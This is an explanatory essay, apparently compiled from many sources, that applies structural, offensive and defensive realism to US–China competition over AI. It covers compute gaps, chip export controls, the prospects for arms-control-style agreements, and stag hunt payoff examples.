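# Realist theories of international relations and US–China rivalry over artificial intelligence

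## Realism and the question of cooperation on AI

Realism is a family of theories in international relations that explain world politics by the competition for power among states with no government above them. These theories bear directly on a dispute in AI policy over whether China's authoritarianism matters for cooperation on AI, or whether any state in China's position would compete with the United States in much the same way.

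Much of the American debate starts from the form of government. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian regimes allows, a passage that Qian quotes and questions in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. A realist would first ask what would change if China had an elected government but the same population, factories and laboratories. If that China would still refuse to come second in a technology that might decide wars, and Washington would still not trust it to come first, then the Communist Party is not the main obstacle to an agreement. A negotiator who believes this will worry less about who rules in Beijing and more about who gains from a deal and how each side could check on the other.

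### Anarchy, self-help and the number of great powers

Realists use the term "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states that can protect them or enforce their agreements. A shopkeeper can take a supplier to court for breaking a contract, but if the United States and China signed a treaty on AI and one of them broke it, no court could make it comply. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but both countries hold a veto there, so it cannot act against either of them. Anarchy in this sense does not mean disorder, and realists accept that trade, diplomacy and long periods of peace occur under it.

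Realists infer from anarchy that states must rely on self-help. Each state has to protect itself with its own resources and with allies that may not come to its aid. How well it does this depends on its strength relative to other states, so realists write mostly about great powers, the states strong enough to put up a serious fight against the strongest state in the world.

Realists also expect states to behave differently depending on polarity, the number of great powers in a system. A system with one great power is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with three or more is multipolar. Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who founded structural realism, argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that competition is more complicated with more than two great powers, because each government must estimate the strength of several rivals and guess whether their coalitions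 will hold. The Cold War was bipolar. Realists disagree about whether Russia is still a great power, but only the United States and China are serious contenders at the frontier of AI.

### Waltz's argument

Waltz set out his theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Earlier writers had traced war to human nature or to bad governments: Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the previous generation, wrote of a lust for power, and Lenin blamed capitalism. Waltz objected that arms races, alliances and wars have kept coming back over the centuries even as rulers, ideologies and constitutions changed constantly, so those changing factors explain the pattern poorly. Teachers often compare states to billiard balls, which differ in colour but all roll the same way. *Realism, Liberalism, and the Rise of China* (2025), a set of MIT seminar notes, uses the same image.

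Waltz preferred a comparison with economics. An economist can explain why competing bakeries charge about the same for a loaf without knowing whether the bakers are greedy or kind. A baker who charges double loses customers, and one who sells below cost goes out of business.

Waltz described the international system by only three features: whether anyone is in charge, whether its members do different jobs, and how capability is distributed among them. In world politics nobody is in charge, so every state has to do roughly the same jobs, such as taxing, policing and defending its territory. Only the distribution of capability varies. His theory is called structural realism because it explains the main patterns of world politics by anarchy and the distribution of power, not the character of states.

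To get from structure to behaviour, Waltz needed an assumption about what states want, and he kept it thin: they want to survive. John Mearsheimer, restating the argument in *Reckless States and Realism*, reduces it to those two premises, anarchy and survival. From them Waltz deduced that states will care greatly about their place in the balance of power and will try to be somewhat stronger than their likely rivals. (In Mearsheimer's own theory they want a good deal more than that.)

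Balances of power follow from this. When one state pulls ahead, the others cannot know what it will do with its strength, so they build up their own forces or ally against it. A balance can form even if every state hopes to come out on top. Waltz thought the pattern lasts because states that neglect their defences tend to suffer for it, and because the rest copy what works, as European armies copied the Prussian general staff after Prussia beat Austria and France. Some copying happens in AI too. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a count by Anthropic in which five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months for their own models to learn from. This fits Waltz's account, though a company chasing a commercial rival would do the same under any theory.

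The premise most open to attack is that outcomes have stayed the same. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945 and now share a currency, even though no world government has appeared. Liberals credit democracy and trade for this change, while structural realists credit the Soviet threat and American protection, which for forty years gave Western Europeans little reason to fear each other. Both explanations fit the timing, which is partly why the dispute has lasted so long.

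### Who gains more, and who feels less safe

The last step in Waltz's argument matters most for agreements on AI. He wrote that states that feel insecure ask who will gain more from a deal, not just whether it benefits both sides.

A wholesaler offers two cafés on the same street a joint contract that would save one of them £100 a week and the other £500. Both would be better off, but the café that saves less may still refuse if it expects its rival to use the extra money to cut prices and drive it out of business. It is worried about relative gains, meaning what it gets from a deal compared with what its rival gets. This worry is more serious for states, because a neighbour that grows richer can buy an army. Waltz added that states also fear dependence, because a state that relies on others for something essential gives them power over it.

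Realists worry that cooperation may benefit a rival more and may make a state dependent on that rival, and sales of advanced AI chips to China raise both worries. The American company earns money and the Chinese buyer gets computing power, but critics in Washington object that the computing power is worth more than the money. Beijing has reason not to build an industry on chips whose supply the American government can cut off.

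How much weight a state gives to relative gains depends on how insecure it feels. The United States worries little about whether Canada gains more from a trade deal, but it does worry about whether China gains more. Qian found that people in Washington had no clear answer when asked how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, and the policies they favoured implied that the larger the lead, the better. Qian attributes this to anxiety and poor information about China's real strengths. A structural realist would find it unsurprising even among calm and well-informed people, since a state with no protector will always find it hard to say how large a lead is enough.

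The security dilemma is a separate problem that can arise even when no deal is being negotiated. It occurs when steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe, so both arm although neither wants to attack. Similarly, someone may buy a large SUV because it protects the family in a crash, but it also does more damage to a small car it hits, which gives drivers of small cars a reason to buy something heavier. Everyone ends up paying more and few are much safer, although nobody meant any harm. In AI, a system that finds flaws in its owner's software so they can be fixed can also find flaws in a rival's software, and the rival cannot tell from outside which use the owner intends.

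### What Waltz's theory implies about China

By Waltz's reasoning, China's form of government should not matter much. Waltz wrote in 2000 that even if every state became democratic, the structure of international politics would remain anarchic, and no state could be sure that a friend would not become an enemy. He granted that democracies rarely fight one another, but he did not think peace could safely depend on governments' good character.

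He took a similar view of new technology. Nuclear weapons, which he considered perhaps the greatest change in the means of war in history, changed how some states protect themselves, but there was still no authority above states to protect them. The same would presumably be true of AI, unless one state gained a lead so large that it could dominate all the others. That state would then be an authority above the rest, and anarchy in the realist sense would be over.

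Cooperation is still possible under these conditions. Waltz insisted that his theory explained recurring patterns and could not predict what a particular government would do next. The United States and the Soviet Union were about as insecure as two states can be, yet in 1972 they signed agreements limiting their missiles. The theory implies that governments in this position will find agreements hard to reach and will watch closely who gains from them, but it doesn't predict how often they will reach agreement anyway.

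### Why AI counts as power, and why chips are the point of control

Waltz judged a state's power by its population and territory, resources, economy, armed forces, and political stability and competence. AI could strengthen several of these at once. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) describe three ways it could affect power: through military force and deterrence, including cyberattacks; through the economic and computing resources behind national power; and through a government's ability to understand what its rivals are up to. They argue that general-purpose technologies have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. One of their examples is the marine chronometer, which was meant to help merchant ships find their longitude but also let European navies reach places that had been safe from them.

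Faster research may be the largest effect. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of ordinary progress, and the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, which deter an attack because they are so hard to find, might no longer be. The United States is planning twelve new ones that it expects to use for decades. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in AI seeming momentous. But Pruet and colleagues also acknowledge that, as of February 2026, nobody had used AI's output on a scale that changed the foundations of national power. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared AI to a feast in front of someone who cannot open their jaw, and told them that the military effect depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb the technology.

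Some specialists doubt that the two countries want the same thing from AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, speaking on a podcast episode by Hass (2026), *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it wants AI in its factories, hospitals and government offices but is less interested than American companies in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task that a person can. Chan thinks the word "race" obscures this difference, which seems right. The difference is a weaker objection to realism than to the word, because a country whose factories produce more is also getting stronger.

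Chips are the easiest AI input to withhold. They have to be physically shipped, and a few firms in the United States and allied or friendly countries dominate the hardest steps in making them. Other inputs are harder to restrict because researchers move and talk, methods leak, and American and Chinese laboratories train largely on the same internet text. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that power cannot make up for a shortage of advanced chips and memory. Governments that want to slow a rival therefore use export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods or knowledge abroad.

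Compute, the computing power AI companies use to train and run their models, is also where the two countries are furthest apart. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate from the think tank IFP that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Export controls are only part of the reason. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories also lack capital, and investment figures support this. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

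### The position in late 2026

The United States leads in the most capable models, probably by six or seven months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, finds that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American and that Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. ChinaTalk gives a similar figure for December 2026, but suspects that the true lead is about two months longer because American companies often hold back their best models before release. A lead of several months can look trivial as a percentage difference in test scores. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of scores on one set of tests in the autumn. On Epoch AI's index, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2025 scored about 5 per cent below OpenAI's best, yet an older OpenAI model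 had passed that score in April. It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking or growing. The UK's AI Security Institute, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, found that the lag of leading Chinese models had shrunk to between four and seven months by July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in November that it could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and to American models' outputs. China is ahead in energy supply and in AI for physical machines, and it installs industrial robots at about nine times the American rate.

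### Where the theories part

Four bodies of theory lead to different expectations about an agreement on AI between the United States and China. Offensive realists, Mearsheimer above all, hold that great powers seek as much power as they can get because having less would leave them unsafe, and they would expect a contest over AI under any Chinese government. Defensive realists also start from anarchy but think that states mostly want security, which they can often get more easily through restraint. Theorists of rising and declining powers focus on the speed of change. A state that is losing ground may act while it still can, because its rival cannot credibly promise not to use the strength it will have later. Liberals emphasize what governments want and whom they answer to, and many of them see an authoritarian China as a harder partner than a democratic one would be.

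Much of the disagreement is over three questions about AI itself. The first is whether AI threatens both countries at once, for instance through systems that nobody can control, and whether that would change what each government wants from the other. The second is how much lasting power a lead would bring. A few months' advantage that the follower soon makes up is worth little, but a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to dominate all others, might seem worth almost any risk. The third is whether each side could check that the other was keeping an agreement, which they would need to settle even if both sincerely wanted to slow down.

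## Offensive realism: why great powers compete for dominance

In Waltz's theory, states want to survive and seek a modest edge over their rivals to help them do so. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that a modest edge is never enough, because a state with no protector cannot know how much power it will one day need. In his view, states therefore take as much power as they can get, and the strongest try to dominate their regions.

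### From fear to the pursuit of power

Mearsheimer, in *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, the chapter he added to the book in 2014, starts from five assumptions:

- States are the main actors in world politics, and they live under anarchy.
- Every state has some military force that it could use to attack others.
- No state can be certain what another intends, and it knows even less about what the other will intend in ten years.
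- Survival is every state's most important goal. It means keeping control of its territory and staying free to make its own policy.
- States are rational, in the sense that they are reasonably good at finding strategies that help them survive.

No single item in this list makes states aggressive, but together they make states fear one another. If there is even a small chance that a well-armed state is hostile, others have reason to worry about it, and they worry more because nobody will come to their rescue. Mearsheimer calls this lack of a rescuer the "9-1-1" problem, after the American emergency number. Under self-help, a state is safest when it is much stronger than anyone who might attack it. Great powers therefore look for chances to shift the balance of power in their favour and to stop others from doing the same.

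The reasoning so far is close to the security dilemma. Mearsheimer adds that a state has no natural point at which to stop seeking power. A state that is twice as strong as its rival today may not be in twenty years, and it would be safer if it were three times as strong.

Offensive realism depends most on the assumption that states cannot be sure of one another's intentions. In a lecture in Athens, *Why Realism Explains Contemporary Geopolitical Developments Better Than Alternative Theories* (2026), Mearsheimer recalled his time in US Air Force intelligence. Analysts there could count Soviet missiles, aircraft and armoured divisions quite accurately, but they never agreed on what Soviet leaders meant to do with them. Even if analysts read today's leaders correctly, they would learn little about what later leaders will want. In a debate with Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former national security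 adviser, Mearsheimer asked him what China would want in twenty or thirty years, given that nobody could even say who would be running it. He concludes that governments tend to assume the worst about intentions and watch capabilities instead. On this view, Deng Xiaoping's policy of growing quietly and talking about peace could never have reassured Washington for long, because Washington would have been watching China's growth.

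### Do the assumptions lead to hegemony, or only to caution?

Many critics accept most of offensive realism's premises but reject its conclusion. *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* (Slenzok, 2025) brings their objections together and adds some from economics. One objection is that Waltz started from much the same premises but concluded that states are content with a balance of power. Even if dominance is worth having, pursuing it may not be wise. By Mearsheimer's own count, great powers have tried to dominate their regions six times in modern history, and only the United States, which had unusually weak neighbours, succeeded. Napoleonic France, imperial Japan and Germany (twice) were defeated, and the Soviet Union collapsed.

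Some invented numbers show how large the gap in the argument is. Suppose a state runs a 5 per cent risk of destruction over the next fifty years if it carries on as it is. It could instead make a bid for hegemony, which has a 40 per cent chance of success and would then make it perfectly safe. If the bid fails, the state is destroyed one time in four. The bid therefore carries a risk of 0.6 × 0.25, or 15 per cent, which is three times the risk of staying put. More generally, a state that cares about nothing except survival should make the bid only if

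(1 − *p*) × *d* < *r*

where *p* is the chance that the bid succeeds, *d* is the chance that a failed bid proves fatal, and *r* is the risk of carrying on without it. Mearsheimer's assumptions do not fix any of these numbers. A country with weak neighbours may have good reason to try for dominance, and a country surrounded by strong ones usually does not. So the assumptions lead to caution, together with an appetite for power wherever it comes cheap.

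Mearsheimer has a partial answer, because rational states in his theory wait for good opportunities to gain power. He wrote in 2014 that China would be making a huge mistake to pick a fight with the American military while China was still so much weaker. He also doesn't expect China to conquer its neighbours, since it is already enormous and could grow until it was able to limit what they do. This is probably the best defence of the theory in China's case, since growth and better technology add to a country's power without conquest, and China would want both anyway. But a state that gathers power only when doing so is easy and fairly safe behaves much like the states in Waltz's theory.

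The step from uncertainty to assuming the worst is also weaker than it looks. Shiping Tang, another critic, regards it as a hidden sixth assumption, and Slenzok agrees that it does not follow from the other five. Canadians cannot be certain that the United States will never invade, but they have good reason to think it won't any time soon, although Donald Trump's talk of making Canada the fifty-first state slightly weakens this example. Rational states also have to work out what other states want in order to plan at all. Mearsheimer himself blames the war in Ukraine largely on Western efforts to bring the country into NATO, which makes sense only if Moscow could infer what the West intended.

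Security is also expensive, and a government that values it highly still has to pay for schools, pensions and growth. The safer a country already is, the less it gains from another warship. Glenn Snyder, whom Slenzok cites, concluded that Mearsheimer had assumed, without saying so, that great powers value security much more highly than Waltz's states do.

These objections seem right about the logic, but they don't rule out the weaker claim that states under anarchy will insure themselves against dangers they think unlikely. In AI, that could still look a lot like a race. A government that sees a one-in-ten chance of a rival using advanced AI against it has reason to fund a large programme of its own. But evidence about the rival's intentions could lower that estimate, whereas a government that always assumes the worst would disregard such evidence.

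### Why a region and not the world

A great power would be safest if it were the only one on earth. Mearsheimer doubts that any country, including the United States, can achieve this. Armies are hard to move and supply across thousands of miles of sea, a problem he calls the stopping power of water, and nationalism makes a conquered people very difficult to rule. At most, a great power can realistically hope to become a regional hegemon, so dominant in its own part of the world that no neighbour or coalition of neighbours can challenge it militarily.

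Mearsheimer and Byun (2026) define regional hegemony in a talk about their joint book. Joshua Byun is a political scientist who works on grand strategy. They consider Europe, East Asia, the Middle East and the Western Hemisphere the four regions that matter, because so much of the world's wealth and population is there. A regional hegemon must be able to defeat any plausible alliance of its neighbours in a conventional war, even if outsiders help them. The Soviet Union controlled Eastern Europe but did not meet this standard, because West Germany, France, Britain and a large American force stood in its way.

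The United States did come to dominate its region. In 1783 it was a weak country along the Atlantic coast, bordered by British and Spanish territory. In Mearsheimer's account, it reached the Pacific within seventy years by buying land, killing and dispossessing Native Americans, and fighting Mexico. By the end of the nineteenth century, the European powers had little influence in the Americas. The United States then spent much of the twentieth century preventing other countries from dominating their own regions, and it helped to defeat or contain imperial Germany, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Because it had nothing to fear at home, it could station its forces almost anywhere.

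### What Mearsheimer expects of China

Mearsheimer thinks China will imitate the United States by trying to become far stronger than India, Japan and Russia, and by trying to push the American military out of Asia, much as the Americans pushed the Europeans out of the Western Hemisphere. He saw an early sign of this in 2010, when Chinese objections led the Obama administration to move a naval exercise out of the Yellow Sea. He does not blame China for this. In the 2026 talk, he said that if he were advising Xi Jinping, he would tell him to seek regional hegemony.

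In *The Inevitable Rivalry*, Mearsheimer (2021) explains why he worries more about China than he did about the Soviet Union. Population and wealth are the main sources of military power, and populous countries that grow rich spend some of the money on weapons. At its peak in the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union had slightly more people than the United States and an economy nearly 60 per cent as large. China in 2021 had four times as many people as the United States and an economy about 70 per cent as large. If China's income per head reached half the American level by 2050, as South Korea's roughly had by 2021, its economy would be 1.8 times the size of America's.

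This argument depends very little on the Communist Party. Mearsheimer writes that the pressure to compete would motivate China's leaders "even if it were a democracy". Americans would be no better at predicting what an elected Chinese government would want in twenty years than what the Communist Party would want.

Mearsheimer does consider Chinese politics when he assesses how dangerous the rivalry will be. He argues that war is more likely than it was in the Cold War, partly because the fighting could stay limited to islands and open sea, and partly because Chinese nationalists regard Taiwan as sacred territory. In the 2026 talk he added, more reassuringly, that China would have less urge as a hegemon to remake other countries because, unlike the Soviet Union and the United States, it has no ideology that it wants to spread everywhere. His points about nationalism and ideology are claims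 about China rather than the international system. They are compatible with the view that a democratic China would compete, but they imply that the kind of state China is could affect how it competes and how likely a war is. Mearsheimer accepts that his theory leaves out such factors and that they matter in some cases. He cites his book with Stephen Walt on the Israel lobby, which explains American policy by domestic politics and so contradicts his theory.

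Mearsheimer argues that the United States should have followed realist logic in the 1990s by giving China harsher terms of trade and strictly controlling exports of advanced technology. Controls would have worked best then because Chinese companies were mostly copying Western products. He would have accepted a trade deal that left Americans worse off too, since the much smaller Chinese economy would have suffered more. This is a clear case of reasoning from relative gains. Instead, the United States helped China grow for a quarter of a century, which Mearsheimer calls possibly the worst strategic blunder any country has made in recent history. His advice may be good in hindsight, but the United States didn't act as his theory says great powers do. He can reply that a country with no serious rival had room to make the mistake.

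Mearsheimer's forecast has shifted somewhat since then. In 2021 he wrote that China would eventually overtake the United States in population and wealth combined if it kept growing at about 5 per cent a year. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (Mearsheimer, 2026) reviews great-power competition since 1800 and looks fifty years ahead. According to a summary in the magazine India's World, he counts three great powers today, with the United States first, China a close second and Russia well behind, and expects the same three in 2076. He does not expect China to overtake the United States by then, because China's population is shrinking and ageing while America can take in immigrants. He remains pessimistic about the rivalry. China could dominate East Asia without being the strongest country in the world, and he thinks at least one major crisis with the United States in the next fifty years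 is "likely, maybe even highly likely".

### Why fear a hegemon on the other side of an ocean?

The stopping power of water creates a difficulty for Mearsheimer. If China could not invade the United States even after dominating East Asia, it is not obvious why Americans should run large risks to prevent that dominance. Many realists think they shouldn't. Mearsheimer and Byun describe a workshop in Washington in January 2024 at which fourteen realist specialists considered how threatening a regional hegemon outside the Western Hemisphere would be to the United States. Mearsheimer and Byun thought it would be very threatening, while the other twelve said moderately threatening at most.

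Byun set out the opposing case with some respect. Robert Art of Brandeis University asked in 2005 what would have happened if Germany and Japan had each won control of their regions in the Second World War. Even without counting nuclear weapons, he found no realistic way for them to seriously harm American security. Christopher Layne thinks the fear of a hegemon in Europe or Asia may be outdated now that nuclear weapons exist, and that American officials have raised this alarm too often. Charles Glaser, whose theory is a form of defensive realism, argued in a 2025 book that the American homeland would remain highly secure with or without commitments in East Asia, and that keeping forces there makes an unnecessary war more likely.

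Mearsheimer and Byun reply that China could threaten the United States without invading it. They argue that nearby enemies are the most dangerous, because armies can march across a border and take land, and that a distant great power can create a nearby enemy by stationing troops in a friendly country, building up one of the hegemon's neighbours, or arming rebels. A distant power usually lacks the strength to spare because rivals in its own region keep it busy, but a regional hegemon has no such rivals. If there were two regional hegemons, each would know that the other was free to create enemies near it, and each would have a reason to act first. Each could also try to shut the other out of the markets in its own region.

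Mearsheimer often uses Cuba as an example. The Soviet Union put nuclear missiles there in 1962, and he argues that the United States was able to get them out because it dominated its own region while the Soviet Union was busy in Europe. A China with no worries in Asia might be much harder to remove from a place like Cuba.

The world has never had two regional hegemons at once, so Byun and Mearsheimer look at countries that tried to become the second. Germany stirred up trouble in Mexico before and during the First World War, and in June 1915 its ambassador in Washington cabled that the Americans were unlikely to attack while they were preoccupied with Mexico. Hitler worried that some European state would one day invite the Americans in, and his government also made plans in Latin America.

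This evidence is suggestive, but both German governments were fighting, or preparing to fight, countries that the United States was likely to help. Their plots show what a state will do during a struggle for its region, which may differ from what it would do after winning. Byun answers that it would be odd for a country to drop its hostile plans just as it became strong enough to carry them out. He adds that even a contented Germany could not have been sure that the Americans would leave it alone. The second answer is stronger, although it again relies on governments assuming the worst.

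Nuclear weapons are a bigger problem for them. Mearsheimer said in the same talk that these weapons are good for deterrence but of little use for attack. He was explaining why a nuclear-armed Japan or South Korea would not stop China from dominating Asia, but the same reasoning implies that American nuclear weapons protect the United States. A distant hegemon would then threaten American trade and freedom of action far more than American survival.

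It seems a rival hegemon could be a moderate threat. A China that could open naval bases in the Caribbean but could not land an army in Florida would be one, and Americans could weigh the drawbacks of living with it against those of preventing it. Byun, however, insists that a rival hegemon must be either very threatening or no threat at all, and that anyone who believes it is no threat should become an isolationist.

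AI could change this argument because software, unlike an army, can easily cross an ocean. If one country's AI could shut down another's power grid or blind its early-warning systems, distance would offer less protection than Art and Layne suppose. But it would then matter little whether the attacker dominated its own region. The United States would have reason to fear Chinese AI even if Japan, India and South Korea kept China occupied in Asia.

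### What Mearsheimer says about AI and chips

Mearsheimer has said little about AI, and most of it is dismissive. In *John Mearsheimer says he hopes future China-US ties could prove him wrong*, an interview for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Liu, Zhao and Yang (2024) asked him whether AI could change the tragedy of great-power politics. He said no, and his reasoning was close to Waltz's view of nuclear weapons. AI might change how states compete, but it does not create an authority above them. Great powers have been rivals both without nuclear weapons, as the United States and Japan were in the 1930s, and with them, as the United States and China are now.

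This seems right about anarchy, but it is a poor reason to think that AI makes little difference. In Xu-Pan (2024), *US scholar*, an interview for China Daily, another state newspaper, Mearsheimer said that a direct war between the two countries was unlikely mainly because nuclear weapons make both sides extremely cautious. So a technology can greatly affect whether great powers fight without making the international system any less anarchic. AI might make great powers either more or less cautious.

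AI also bears on several of the theory's premises. Mearsheimer argues that governments can count capabilities but not intentions. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a country has, but they cannot easily tell what an unreleased model can do, so each side may be guessing about capabilities as well. His forecast for 2076 depends partly on birth rates and immigration, which would matter less if machines did much of the work. He also thinks oceans and nationalism make global hegemony impossible. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could overcome those obstacles, his theory would imply a much fiercer contest, because he holds that great powers would dominate the whole world if they could.

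In the talk with Byun, Mearsheimer treated AI more simply, as one of the advanced technologies that the United States helped China, a country with four times its population, to develop and that China would eventually turn into military power. *Offensive Realism and the Rise of China*, an article in E-International Relations, objects that his emphasis on armed force leads him to overstate the risk of war and overlook competition over emerging technologies. A former American official in the audience raised a similar worry, and Mearsheimer answered that he counts technology as part of wealth. The answer is reasonable, but it gives a government little help in deciding which technologies to withhold from a rival, or for how long.

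He is sceptical of American chip restrictions. He told Xu-Pan that they could hurt China in the short term, but that China had plenty of brilliant engineers and would build a highly sophisticated chip industry of its own. In his view, the United States had its chance to slow China's growth in the 1990s and early 2000s. He made a similar point in his 2021 essay, where he regretted that controls had not come earlier.

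Two years after that interview, the restrictions were still one reason Chinese laboratories had far less compute than American ones. Mearsheimer might still be right about the long run, since building a chip industry takes many years. Even so, a five-year delay is worth a lot to the United States if the important advances in AI arrive in that time. If they come later, the main effect of the delay may be to give China a good reason to stop buying American.

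### What kinds of agreement the theory allows

Mearsheimer's theory allows for cooperation between rivals, most naturally in an alliance against a common threat, and he wants the United States to lead such an alliance against China. He also wants the United States to stick to containment, which means stopping China's power from spreading or growing, and to do as little as possible to roll back the power China already has. A government that followed this advice could restrict chip sales to China, but it would have to think hard before sabotaging Chinese data centres.

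Rivals can also make deals. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* Mearsheimer accepted that they may sign arms control agreements, as the superpowers did during the Cold War, that roughly reflect the existing distribution of power and address each side's fear of cheating. In the 2021 essay he recommended agreements to avoid incidents at sea and other accidental clashes, and clear rules about what each side would not tolerate. He told Xu-Pan that climate change and nuclear proliferation call for joint efforts, though cooperation "will always be subordinated to the competition". As a newer example, he said in the 2026 talk that China had pressed Iran to negotiate with the United States because a world depression would hurt China as much as anyone.

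The requirement that an agreement reflect the distribution of power is a serious obstacle to a deal on slowing AI. Suppose the United States has 16 units of compute and China has one. If both freeze, China agrees to stay far behind. If both accept a limit of four units, the United States gives up three-quarters of its compute while China can quadruple its own. If both cut by half, the ratio stays at 16 to one. Each of these deals would make AI development slower or more predictable, but one of the two governments would have a strong reason to refuse it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Agreements that don't affect the balance of power should be easier to reach, such as a hotline for AI accidents or a promise to keep people in charge of launching nuclear weapons.

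Someone at the talk asked Mearsheimer and Byun why two regional hegemons would not agree to stay out of each other's regions. There would be only two of them, each could see what the other was doing, and both would be around for a long time. Theorists of cooperation expect deals to last under these conditions. Mearsheimer replied that great powers hardly ever cooperate, and that whoever broke the deal first would get to fight in the other's region. The questioner countered that if one hostile move does not cripple the victim, the victim can retaliate, and both sides learn that they are better off leaving each other alone. Mearsheimer said the first move need not be crippling so long as it left the victim fighting close to home.

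The questioner made the stronger argument, at least for cases where a single violation does limited harm and the victim can retaliate. For AI, the outcome would depend on how much a country could gain by cheating for a few months before its rival noticed. The threat of retaliation may be enough to sustain an agreement if the gain is small, but Mearsheimer's pessimism is much easier to defend if those months could bring a lasting advantage.

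Mearsheimer's theory is less useful to policymakers who have to manage the rivalry. Karkour (2026), in *Public intellectual and the prison of theory*, argues that Mearsheimer sets limits on what states can do but gives little thought to how policymakers should handle the consequences. The criticism is fair for AI. The theory implies that agreements on accidents are easier to reach than limits on compute, but it does not help policymakers decide which accidents to worry about or how much to concede for an agreement.

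### What would prove him wrong

"What would prove me wrong is if we had good relations," Mearsheimer told Liu and colleagues. He said he hoped China could rise peacefully but did not expect it to. This is a fair test but a very slow one, and bad relations would not prove him right, because people who blame the Communist Party for the rivalry also expect them.

Some of his shorter-range predictions are easier to check. In 2014 he expected most of China's neighbours to join the United States in containing it, including India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Russia and Vietnam. Russia has sided with China instead. India's World reports that he regards this as an important anomaly and attributes it to NATO's expansion. If he is right, a policy that Washington chose for liberal reasons influenced Russia, one of the three states his theory is mainly about, more than the balance of power did.

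Critics also say that the theory could be self-fulfilling. If officials in both capitals believe that rivalry is unavoidable, each side will prepare for it and take the other's preparations as proof. Byun says the book answers this objection. The objection still matters for interpreting the evidence, because Mearsheimer's ideas may have reached officials in both countries. He has a large following in China, where his book signings draw crowds, and he sees his own reasoning about containing China in Trump's national security strategy of November 2025.

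A US–China agreement on AI would not by itself count against John Mearsheimer's theory, because he already expects the two governments to cooperate on accidents and on dangers such as proliferation. He would find it much harder to explain a lasting agreement in which the leading country gave up an advantage it could safely have kept and used.

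## Defensive realism: when restraint makes rivals safer

The main idea of defensive realism is that a leading country may have good reason to give up an advantage if the advantage frightens its rival into doing something dangerous. Defensive realists agree with Mearsheimer that states live under anarchy and cannot be sure of one another's intentions, but they disagree with him about how much danger this creates. They think the danger depends on geography, weapons and what each side knows about the other, so two states under anarchy may have to compete fiercely in one period and be able to relax in another.

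Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, set out the best-known version in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). After describing how badly things can go for states without a protector, he asked "why are we not all dead?" He used two simple games to give part of the answer.

### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can run off after a rabbit, and then the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather share the stag, and leaves only because he fears that another will leave first. A stag hunt is a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do so, and to defect if it does not.

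In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. For example, two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road would both earn more if both kept their prices high. But each can take the other's customers by undercutting it, and each needs to cut its prices if the other already has.

If AI is a stag hunt, mistrust is the main obstacle to an agreement, and better information could remove it. If it is a prisoner's dilemma played once, each government would cheat even if it were certain the other would keep its word. Opponents of a moratorium on superintelligence usually reason as if AI were a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites other writers who consider the race a problem of trust, but its own model can produce either game, depending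 on how bad each government thinks it would be to lose control of AI, how far ahead the leader is, and how much the winner gains. A race is hardest to avoid when the two countries are nearly level and the winner takes almost everything.

Governments can also overlook the cooperative option. In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, wrote a memorandum on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and favoured building. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which also leaves out the possibility that both rivals hold back.

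### How much trust cooperation needs

Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to hold back a dangerous kind of AI, with payoffs invented for illustration. If both hold back, each gets 4 points. If both go ahead, each gets 2. If only one goes ahead, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. This is a stag hunt, because both governments do best when both hold back.

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. A government that holds back can expect 4*p* points. One that goes ahead can expect 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to hold back should therefore go ahead, even though each would score highest if both held back.

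Now suppose the government improves its defences, perhaps by making its power grid and military networks much harder to break into. If the rival cheats, the government gets 1 point instead of 0. Holding back is now worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and the threshold falls to 1/2. The same 60 per cent trust is now enough to justify holding back.

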